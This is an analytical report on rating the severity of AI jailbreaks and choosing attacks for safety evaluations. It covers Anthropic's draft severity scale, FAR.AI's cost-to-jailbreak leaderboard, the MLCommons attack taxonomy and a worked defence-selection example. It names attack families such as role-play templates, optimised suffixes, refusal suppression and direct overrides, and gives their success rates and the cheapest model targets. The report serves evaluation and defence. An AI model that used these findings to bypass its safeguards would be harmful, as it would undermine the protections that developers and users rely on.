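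On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

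CNAS describes the severity of the jailbreak as contested. Anthropic had called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both descriptions can be true, because a very credible partner can report a minor problem, but they give no common basis for deciding whether this problem was minor.

Anthropic argued that the attack was minor mainly by comparing Fable 5 with less capable models. Many of them could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests to Fable 5 now go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the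 same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Fortune*.

Even if the government and Anthropic had agreed on the technique's success rate, they could still have disagreed about whether its results were dangerous.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of Fable 5 into three classes. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request in the "safety margin", the probably innocent requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June in the minor class. A wider safety margin blocks more harmless requests, which creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks. A tester who counted every bypass as a success could report a higher success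 rate against a more cautious system.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four axes:

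| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on only one vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
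| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or about as easy to find as if it were |

A rater first scores capability gain. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, which the rater may then raise but not lower.

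Two of the axes concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and a jailbreak scores higher if its output would help experts as well as novices. The score falls if only an expert could tell the good results from the bad, since the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might take a very experienced prompter to carry out and produce work that would impress a professional hacker, or it might be easy to carry out and produce work that would not.

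Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a fixed multiple of harm. Adding points then multiplies the underlying quantities, as the simple model of expected harm in the previous section does. This works only if a point stands for about the same multiple on every axis.

Suppose each axis ran from 0 to 4 and each point tripled the harm. A well-known trick that makes a model slightly better than a free scanner might score 1, 4, 4 and 4, totaling 13. A secret technique that finds flaws most experts couldn't, but only of one type and with much effort, might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, totaling 6. The seven-point gap would make the well-known trick 3⁷, or 2,187, times as serious. Few security teams would accept that result, so the weights on the axes matter a great deal.

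The rule for raising levels deals with some of these cases. Anthropic gives three possible reasons to go above the calculated level:

- The jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix that would work in the near term.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed ones to make the overall risk materially worse.

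The scale lists reasons to raise the calculated rating but none to lower it, so a rater cannot correct the result if the calculation overrates the famous trick. Overrating is probably the better error for a safety scale, but it has a downside when a high rating can lead a government to take a product off the market.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, logging software built into a huge number of other programs. According to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, researchers at Alibaba discovered it in November 2021, and it received 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) write in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* that the flaw's disclosure that December set off an "unprecedented wave of global scanning and exploitation".

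Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been rated severe because it gave attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere. Today the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing.

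Its attack success rate would also be the same in both cases. No measurement of only the attack and the model would distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what other tools can do. A severity rating therefore needs a date, and somebody has to revise it as those tools improve. The rule against lowering a level limits raters only within one assessment, so a later assessment can still give a lower level, as the example shows.

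Anthropic uses the same reasoning to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. If many models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic thinks it's good for Fable 5 to find it too, because defenders can then fix it.

Measuring a jailbreak's gain against other tools can understate its seriousness when those tools give the same help only if they are jailbroken too. The leave-one-out values discussed earlier have the same weakness. Suppose five models can all write the same dangerous program, but only when jailbroken. Each jailbreak adds nothing beyond the other four, so each could be rated CJS-0, yet attackers would lose something important if developers fixed all five. Zero is the right score when ordinary models give the same help without a jailbreak, but here it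 would let each developer cite the others' failures as a reason not to worry about its own.

A rater could avoid this by excluding jailbroken models from the comparison or by rating the five jailbreaks as a group. Either change would make the scale harsher on developers and bring the rating closer to the harm that a coordinated fix could prevent.

### Where success rate comes in

Success rate isn't one of the four axes, but two of them partly cover it. An attack's success rate over a varied list of requests is partly a measure of breadth. The number of tries the attack needs on each request is part of ease of weaponisation.

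Rating breadth and ease of use separately is an improvement, as the earlier example of two models with the same 20% success rate for one try shows. The first model always complies with the same 20 requests out of 100, while the second complies with every request one time in five. On Anthropic's axes, the first model's jailbreak is narrow but easy to use, and the second's is broad but takes about five tries per request. An attacker who wants help with one of the other 80 requests will fail with the first model but will probably succeed with the second in a few minutes.

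Both axes count in full if the capability gain is above zero and not at all if it is zero. A jailbreak that works on every request, on the first try, could therefore still be rated CJS-0, while an unreliable one could get a high level because of a single result. A ranking by severity could differ a lot from a ranking by success rate, unless the attacks unlock similar capabilities.

Anthropic notes that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step task, so breadth matters more for harms that require several steps. Suppose a project needs help with five steps, and a technique's chances of success on each are independent. A technique that works on 75% of requests would cover all five about 24% of the time, while one that works on 40% would do so about 1% of the time. The first technique is over 20 times as likely to help with the whole project, although its success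 rate is less than twice as high.

### Other axes and other raters

CNAS published its own list of four axes on June 26, a few days before Anthropic outlined its proposal. Three of them overlap heavily with Anthropic's. Universality is close to breadth, though it also covers whether a jailbreak works across unrelated domains. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

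The fourth axis, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that keep working throughout a conversation or a long agentic task. CNAS reports, citing the documentation for Fable 5, that the UK AI Security Institute needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer agentic work. Depth seems worth scoring separately because much of the most damaging cybersecurity work takes many steps, and jailbroken models can lose more of their skill on long tasks than on single questions.

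CNAS also proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency collect reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and then assess their severity. Depending on the result, the government's response could range from asking for a patch to cutting off public access.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that developers often use unpublished rubrics, which vary so much that one company's most severe finding might hardly interest another. Developers also have a conflict of interest when they rate jailbreaks of their own models, because they like to advertise how well those models withstand testing and so gain from understating severity. Both writers have had their own findings rated by developers. Gleave runs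 FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, and says these developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft and would like similar scales for other dangers, such as biological weapons. A published scale makes it easier to see where two raters disagree. But Anthropic's rule that a level can't go down offers only limited protection against a biased rater, because a developer who can't lower the final level can still give low scores on the axes. Developers would be most tempted to do this for capability gain, where a zero ends the process.

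In the Fable 5 case, a zero or very low score for the Amazon jailbreak would be correct if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. But that score would also favour Anthropic the most, and Anthropic both ran the comparison and led the work on the scale. To guard against this conflict of interest, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrode the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

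In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. If all the members adopted one scale, that would answer the complaint about inconsistent rubrics, but the conflict of interest would remain unless someone outside the companies applied the scale or checked the results.

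### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI scores a model by estimating how much it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines this as a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity.

The team broke known jailbreaks down into their basic building blocks and wrote software that recombines these into a vast range of new attacks. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, under the same conditions for each. The results, which it published in July 2026, were very uneven:

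| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain tested; $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

This measure uses success rate only as a threshold of 75%, so an attack that works on 74% of requests doesn't count. If two jailbreaks each work on 80% of requests but one costs $58 to find and the other $14,000, far more people could find the cheaper one, even though an ordinary comparison of attacks would rate them equally strong. Ignoring attacks below the threshold is a reasonable simplification for projects with many steps, but an attacker who needs only one answer could do well with an attack that falls far short of 75%.

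A simple model shows why it is expensive to demonstrate that a system is secure. Suppose that each candidate attack costs c dollars to test and that a fraction f of candidates are universal jailbreaks. If the attacker tries candidates at random, the average cost of finding one is

c / f.

If each candidate costs $1 and one in 50 is universal, finding a universal one costs $50 on average. More generally, if each candidate costs c and a fraction f of them are universal, the average cost is c/f. If a tester tries N candidates and none is universal, f could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence, so the average cost could be as low as cN/3. To show with 95% confidence that the average is above $14,000, the tester would have to spend about $42,000 without finding a universal candidate. On a weak model, the tester would find one almost at once.

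The formula's result also depends heavily on the attacker. FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, it found that real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. With the same number of candidates, that would cut the average cost to about a tenth.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also notes that the team tested a representative set of attacks and held some back, so a model with no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard may still have one. It adds that the dollar figures apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and don't represent a market price. Within a week of the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models for which the leaderboard had listed none. This doesn't contradict the leaderboard, which covers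 a fixed search method, but it is a good reason not to treat a failure to find a universal jailbreak as proof that none exists.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse. An average over all harmful requests would mostly reflect the requests that are easier to jailbreak.

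FAR.AI's price ranks models, whereas Anthropic's scale rates individual jailbreaks. FAR.AI chooses requests from dangerous domains, but the price doesn't depend on how much the answers would help an attacker. A $24 jailbreak is less worrying than its price suggests if the model can't provide anything beyond what's in a good textbook. Anthropic's scale measures that help, but the effort of finding the jailbreak is only part of one axis.

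The price can also go out of date quickly, because it is what the first attacker pays. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, everyone else can use it for free until the developer blocks it. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used components that a person could find in about 15 minutes on public forums and in code repositories.

FAR.AI argues that the capable model with the weakest safeguards largely determines everyone's security, because an attacker who fails with one model will try another. This makes it harder to rate a jailbreak of a strong model. If Grok 4.5 would give the same help for $24, an expensive jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little for the attacker. The jailbreak becomes serious when Fable 5 can do something the cheaper models can't.

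### Severity is not a forecast

The Frontier Model Forum's proposal follows the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Log4Shell scored 10 out of 10. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains that CVSS, owned by the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), is meant to help security teams quickly judge how severe a software flaw is. CVSS and Anthropic's scale measure different things, so their scores are not directly comparable. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, so Log4Shell keeps its 10 even though every scanner can now detect it, while a jailbreak that finds the same flaw today scores zero on Anthropic's scale.

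Severity also differs from the chance that anyone will exploit a flaw. Attackers ignore many severe flaws because the flaws are awkward to use, affect few worthwhile targets or have easier alternatives. FIRST therefore also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

Suppose that a company has 1,000 known flaws in its software and attackers will exploit 50 of them. The company could fix everything that is rated severe, or everything that a forecast marks as likely to be exploited:

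| Fix everything that is | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Share of all exploited flaws caught | Share of the work that was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated severe | 500 | 40 | 80% | 8% |
| Forecast as likely to be exploited | 60 | 30 | 60% | 50% |

These numbers are made up, but they show why a team with limited time might want a forecast as well as a severity score. The severity rule catches more of the exploited flaws but takes more than eight times as much work. But if one of the 20 flaws the forecast missed could shut down a hospital, the company would have been right to look at severity too.

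Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes the same connection and draws lessons about scoring jailbreaks from two decades of CVSS and EPSS. One lesson is that turning a severity scale into a forecast requires records of what attackers did. The hypothetical and historical cases in Anthropic's draft show how the scoring works, but they don't test whether a jailbreak rated CJS-3 leads to more misuse than one rated CJS-1.

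The capability tests on which such ratings rely have a similar gap. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that measuring what a model can do doesn't show how much risk it poses. It gives historical examples of capabilities that safety researchers spent a lot of effort on but that never became practical threats. It recommends that risk assessments include operational factors and analyze impact. Anthropic's axes for ease and discoverability cover some operational factors, but a rater still has to guess how many people would want to use the jailbreak.

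Testing a jailbreak scale against outcomes would be harder than testing a scale for software flaws. After Log4Shell became public, each organisation that used Log4j had to find and update its own copies, so attackers had plenty of time to exploit those not yet updated. The developer of a hosted AI model can block a jailbreak for all its users at once. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. If that works, a CJS-4 jailbreak may lead to less misuse than a CJS-2 jailbreak that was fixed more slowly. A comparison that ignored these fixes would then make the scale look useless because the company had acted on its ratings.

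A fairer test would compare jailbreaks by the amount of misuse per day between their discovery and their repair. Raters would also have to commit to their scores before seeing any outcomes. Models with downloadable weights would be useful cases, because their developers can't recall the copies that people already have. But misuse of those copies is also the hardest to observe.

Checking whether raters agree would be much easier. Several teams, at least one of them from outside the company that made the model, could independently score the same 30 or so jailbreaks. If their levels differed widely, the ratings couldn't predict much, for the same reason that noisy success rates can't. Capability gain would be the most useful axis to check, because the same jailbreak can land on different levels if one rater gives it a 0 and another a 1. Anthropic and the US government also seem to have disagreed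 about this in June.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reported jailbreaks on one scale, tell every affected developer, and publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long each took to fix. Developers would still have to add data from their own monitoring on how often people used each jailbreak before it was fixed.

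## Which attacks should a safety evaluation study?

It depends on what the evaluation is for. An attack that never succeeds can't show that one model is weaker than another, but it may still supply good examples for a defence. Four common purposes call for different choices:

| Purpose | Choose attacks by |
|---|---|
| Compare models | Success rate, with the same attempt budget for every model and a judge validated on each of them |
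| Build a defence | Defensive value of sets of attacks |
| Estimate danger | Severity, and the cost of finding and using the attack |
| Find unknown failures | Variety |

### Choosing by purpose

An attack helps to compare models only if it works better on some than on others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's price estimates, describes running the same pool of 1,500 attacks on every model. The pool clearly separated Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it couldn't rank the last two against each other because it contained no universal jailbreak for either. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Such attacks work better on robust models but cost too much to run in such numbers. An evaluator who wants to rank the strongest models would have to pay for some of these adaptive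 attacks.

Of the 1,500 attacks, 1,000 were random combinations of known techniques, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. Both sets exposed the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and risk domain. But far more of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks: 77% compared with 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5, and 46% compared with 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An easily produced random sample can therefore show where a model is weak, but anyone estimating the danger has to specify how skilled the attacker is.

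To estimate danger, evaluators also need requests for content that is harmful whatever the user's stated purpose. Timm and colleagues asked experts to check this for half of their 360 requests. Asking how to get a gun for a shooting fails this test, because without the stated purpose it is an ordinary question about buying a gun.

A strict judge can undercount successful attacks. On 600 answers that people had labelled, FAR.AI's judge counted only 2.3% of failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the leaderboard probably counts too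 few universal jailbreaks.

For building a defence, the best guide is the defensive value of whole sets, or residual success if the defence is a fixed filter.

Variety matters most when evaluators are searching for unknown failures. Suppose that only one of 20 groups of attacks exposes a flaw, and that 30% of the variants in that group do so. An evaluator who runs 20 tests from one randomly chosen group will find the flaw about 5% of the time, while an evaluator who runs one test from each group will find it 30% of the time.

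Current benchmarks miss many kinds of attack. Shvets (2026) used 932 security studies to draw up a grid of four targets by six techniques, and checked six public benchmarks against its 24 cells. The three main benchmarks, HarmBench and two for AI agents, don't overlap, but together they cover at most a quarter of the grid. No standard test covers attacks that disrupt a service, although published attacks of this kind can make a model process 46 times as much text.

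### How MLCommons chooses its attacks

When evaluators pick attacks informally, famous styles tend to crowd out less visible ones, according to Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. A model can then look robust because it handles the famous styles well. Their remedy, which MLCommons adopted for its jailbreak benchmark, is to classify attacks by how they change the prompt and then sample from every class:

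| Family | Categories |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | One-off changes to spelling or wording; reusable changes found by systematic search |
| Encoding abuse | Codes and unusual characters; structured formats that wrap the request |
| Overt carriers | Direct instructions to override the rules; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Misleading context; requests assembled from fragments |

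The eight categories divide into 17 mechanisms, and every attack belongs to exactly one. The researchers built the scheme from publications and practitioners' collections from 2015 to 2025. They excluded attacks that no longer work on modern models, need several turns of conversation, or are described in too little detail to classify. The scheme therefore omits the multi-turn attacks that held up so well against added defences in the tests by Xu and colleagues. A new attack can also be included because it gets a lot of press coverage or spreads quickly among practitioners, so fame still affects the selection, though the researchers record these cases separately.

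Maple and colleagues implemented 12 published attacks for version 1.0 of the benchmark, including at least one from each category. They tried different configurations of each attack on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the ones that succeeded most often. They therefore used success rate to choose the version of each attack, but not to choose which categories to include. Choosing versions this way is sensible for testing robustness, because a weak version of an attack would make every model look safe. It is less suitable for finding attacks that are useful for developing a defence.

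Fifteen prompts are also very few for choosing the best configuration. With one answer per prompt from each of the three models, a configuration with a true success rate of 30% would score higher than one with 40% roughly one time in seven. MLCommons (2026) recommends creating several variants of each mechanism and documenting the rules for selecting them, which would make the results depend less on a single choice.

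The benchmark uses 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Each request had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 systems in earlier screening, while most of the others usually answered safely. Requests like these leave room for an attack to make a difference. For each of the eight systems, comparing the answers to the plain and rewritten requests gives the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attacks − safe-response rate under attack.

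The average gap was 7.6 percentage points across all eight systems but about 21 points across the three smaller ones, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. The larger systems may be more robust. But two of the three models used to choose the configurations were small, so the attacks may also be better suited to small models. One of those two, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the systems tested, which Maple and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated its gap.

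MLCommons reported that all 39 models in an earlier version of the benchmark scored worse under attack than without it, while three of the eight in version 1.0 scored better under attack. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions, so the difference isn't evidence that models in general have improved.

Role-play and templates had the highest average rate of unsafe answers, 35.7%, followed by structured formats at 32.8%. Codes, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation had average rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Testing only one attack from each family would have been misleading, because role-play and direct overrides are in the same family but had very different rates. The results for misleading context are missing because the judge couldn't score that attack properly.

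The attacks also changed how the hazards ranked by rate of unsafe answers. Without attacks, indiscriminate weapons had the second-lowest rate, at 3.65%. Under attack, the rate was 17.85%, higher than for five of the other ten hazards. The rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, although the first figure represents just three unsafe answers out of 192. Someone using the benchmark to estimate danger should look at these rates before the overall average.

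All these rates depend on a judge that makes many errors. In a human-labelled sample, it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. If it made errors at those rates throughout the benchmark, the overall measured rate under attack would be at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65%. The labelled sample must therefore contain harder cases than the benchmark as a whole, so its error rates can't be used to correct the results. The judge may make more mistakes on stories and structured answers than on plain ones, which could explain part of the gap.

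### Four places for twelve attacks

An evaluator can combine several of these criteria to build a defence. In this example, all the success rates and scores are invented. A company wants to put refusal examples from four attacks into its model's prompt, and has twelve candidates:

| Attack | Success rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix, version A | 62% | Keep |
| Optimised suffix, version B | 58% | Drop, near-duplicate of A |
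| Translation | 50% | Drop, answers only repeat the request |
| Persona template, version A | 46% | Keep |
| Persona template, version B | 44% | Drop, near-duplicate of A |
| Iterative refinement | 35% | Keep |
| Conversation over several turns | 33% | Keep |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | Keep |
| Past tense | 14% | Keep |
| Base64 | 6% | Drop, low success in a group already tested |
| JSON format | 4% | Keep, untested group |
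| Fictional scene | 0% | Keep, untested group |

The evaluator first drops attacks with no plausible route to harm, after reading some of the "successful" answers to see whether anybody could use them. The translation attack fails this check. The fictional scene has no successful answers to read, but it stays because people share prompts like it widely and a success would probably be usable. An attack with useless answers might still make a good refusal example, but the evaluator accepts losing some of these to save defence runs.

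The next step is to merge near-duplicates, but which attacks count as duplicates depends on the classification. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a paper on detecting jailbreaks, sorts them into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and privilege escalation, while MLCommons uses four. An evaluator who kept one attack from each MLCommons family would probably have to choose between refusal suppression and the fictional scene. It is safer to merge only attacks that share most of their wording or method.

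The evaluator then drops attacks that succeed less than 10% of the time, but keeps at least one from any group that the company has never tested. Under this rule, the evaluator keeps the JSON format and the fictional scene, and would also have kept role-play on Llama-3-8B.

Eight attacks remain for the greedy search. The scores below are the share of 500 test prompts that the defended model resists, and each column adds one attack to those already chosen:

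| Attack | Alone | Second attack | Third attack | Fourth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | **0.74** | | | |
| Fictional scene | 0.72 | **0.83** | | |
| Optimised suffix A | 0.66 | 0.80 | **0.88** | |
| JSON format | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.86 | **0.91** |
| Iterative refinement | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Conversation over several turns | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Persona template A | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
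| Past tense | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| **Defence runs** | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The persona template is the second-best attack alone, but adding it to refusal suppression raises the score by only 0.01. The last choice, between the JSON format and iterative refinement, is practically a tie, since each score has a standard error of about 0.013. The evaluator could reasonably choose iterative refinement if it seemed more dangerous.

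The four attacks with the highest success rates are the two suffixes, translation and persona template A. Choosing them would have missed refusal suppression, the JSON format and the fictional scene, and used two of the four places on near-duplicates. If a defence built from those four scored 0.78, it would let through 22% of the test prompts, compared with 9% for one built from the greedy set.

The search takes 26 defence runs, compared with 42 if it had included all twelve attacks and 70 if it had tested every possible set of four from the shortlist. If each run takes half an hour, the search takes 13 hours. If each run involves adversarial training, which Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2024 as taking 16 hours, the search takes more than 17 days on one machine.

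A team can choose attacks without any defence runs by taking the four most successful on the shortlist: suffix A, persona template A, iterative refinement and the multi-turn conversation. If that set scored 0.86, the shortlist alone would account for 0.08 of the 0.13 improvement, and the search would add only 0.05. A team that has to fine-tune a model for every run might well skip the search.

### Objections to defensive value

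Defensive value is specific to one model and one defence, so no single ranking of attacks holds for everyone. That is a good reason not to copy the best set from somebody else's paper, but it isn't much of a drawback for a company choosing examples for its own model and defence. Success rates also vary between models. Role-play had a success rate of zero on Llama-3-8B, but the highest of any reported category in the MLCommons benchmark. A developer with several models could repeat the search on a second one and prefer sets that do well on both.

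Defensive value is also meaningless for a defence that uses no attack data, such as a fixed safety reminder, as Zhou and colleagues concede. For such defences, an evaluation has to use residual success instead. But the objection doesn't apply to every defence outside the model, because many filters learn from examples of attacks. Peng and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned one on imitations of new jailbreaks.

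Evaluators could also overfit to the held-out tests. The remedy, as before, is a final test on attack families that weren't used in the search. Ranking attacks by success rate requires similar care. Maple and colleagues chose their attack configurations using separate development prompts, so that choice doesn't inflate the final rates. They also keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train on them, but this wouldn't stop evaluators from overfitting to their own tests.

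The most serious objection is that outside evaluators can usually only send prompts to a commercial model. They can add refusal examples to their own prompts, but they can't retrain the model or its filters. Zhou and colleagues designed their method to need only the score for each set of attacks, so a developer could run the tests and share the scores without revealing how its defence works. The evaluator would then have to trust the developer's scores. The evaluator could use an open-weight model instead, but the best set of attacks for one model may not be the best for the other.

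Even ordinary attack tests can be difficult to arrange. MLCommons limited version 1.0 to open-weight models partly because the terms of commercial services may prohibit adversarial testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers who find a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to report it to the company. Until these conditions change, mostly developers will be able to use defensive value, and outside evaluators will have to rely on success rates.

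### What success rate does well

Measuring success rates takes less work than running the greedy search. Testing the twelve attacks in the example on 100 requests each takes 1,200 answers from the model, while the greedy search takes 13,000 and requires building 26 defences. Measuring success rates also doesn't require choosing a defence first, which matters when a model is new and nobody has decided how to protect it.

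A single real success proves that a weakness exists, even if the requests were unrepresentative or the attack was allowed many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise many comparisons of success rates, but they exempt testing that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour, because it doesn't depend on a rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so one success is often enough to act on. An attack's defensive value doesn't prove that a weakness exists, because an attack can lead to an excellent defence without ever having worked.

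Maple and colleagues discuss the known problems with attack success rate but still use it, because people understand it and can compare it with earlier work. They report it alongside the rate without an attack, which seems the right compromise.

Success rate also worked fairly well for choosing four attacks for Ministral-3-8B. A high success rate is a good reason to shortlist an attack, but a low one is a weaker reason to leave it out, especially if nobody has tested anything similar. Somebody should read the model's answer to check that the judge was right before an evaluator reports a success as proof of a weakness.
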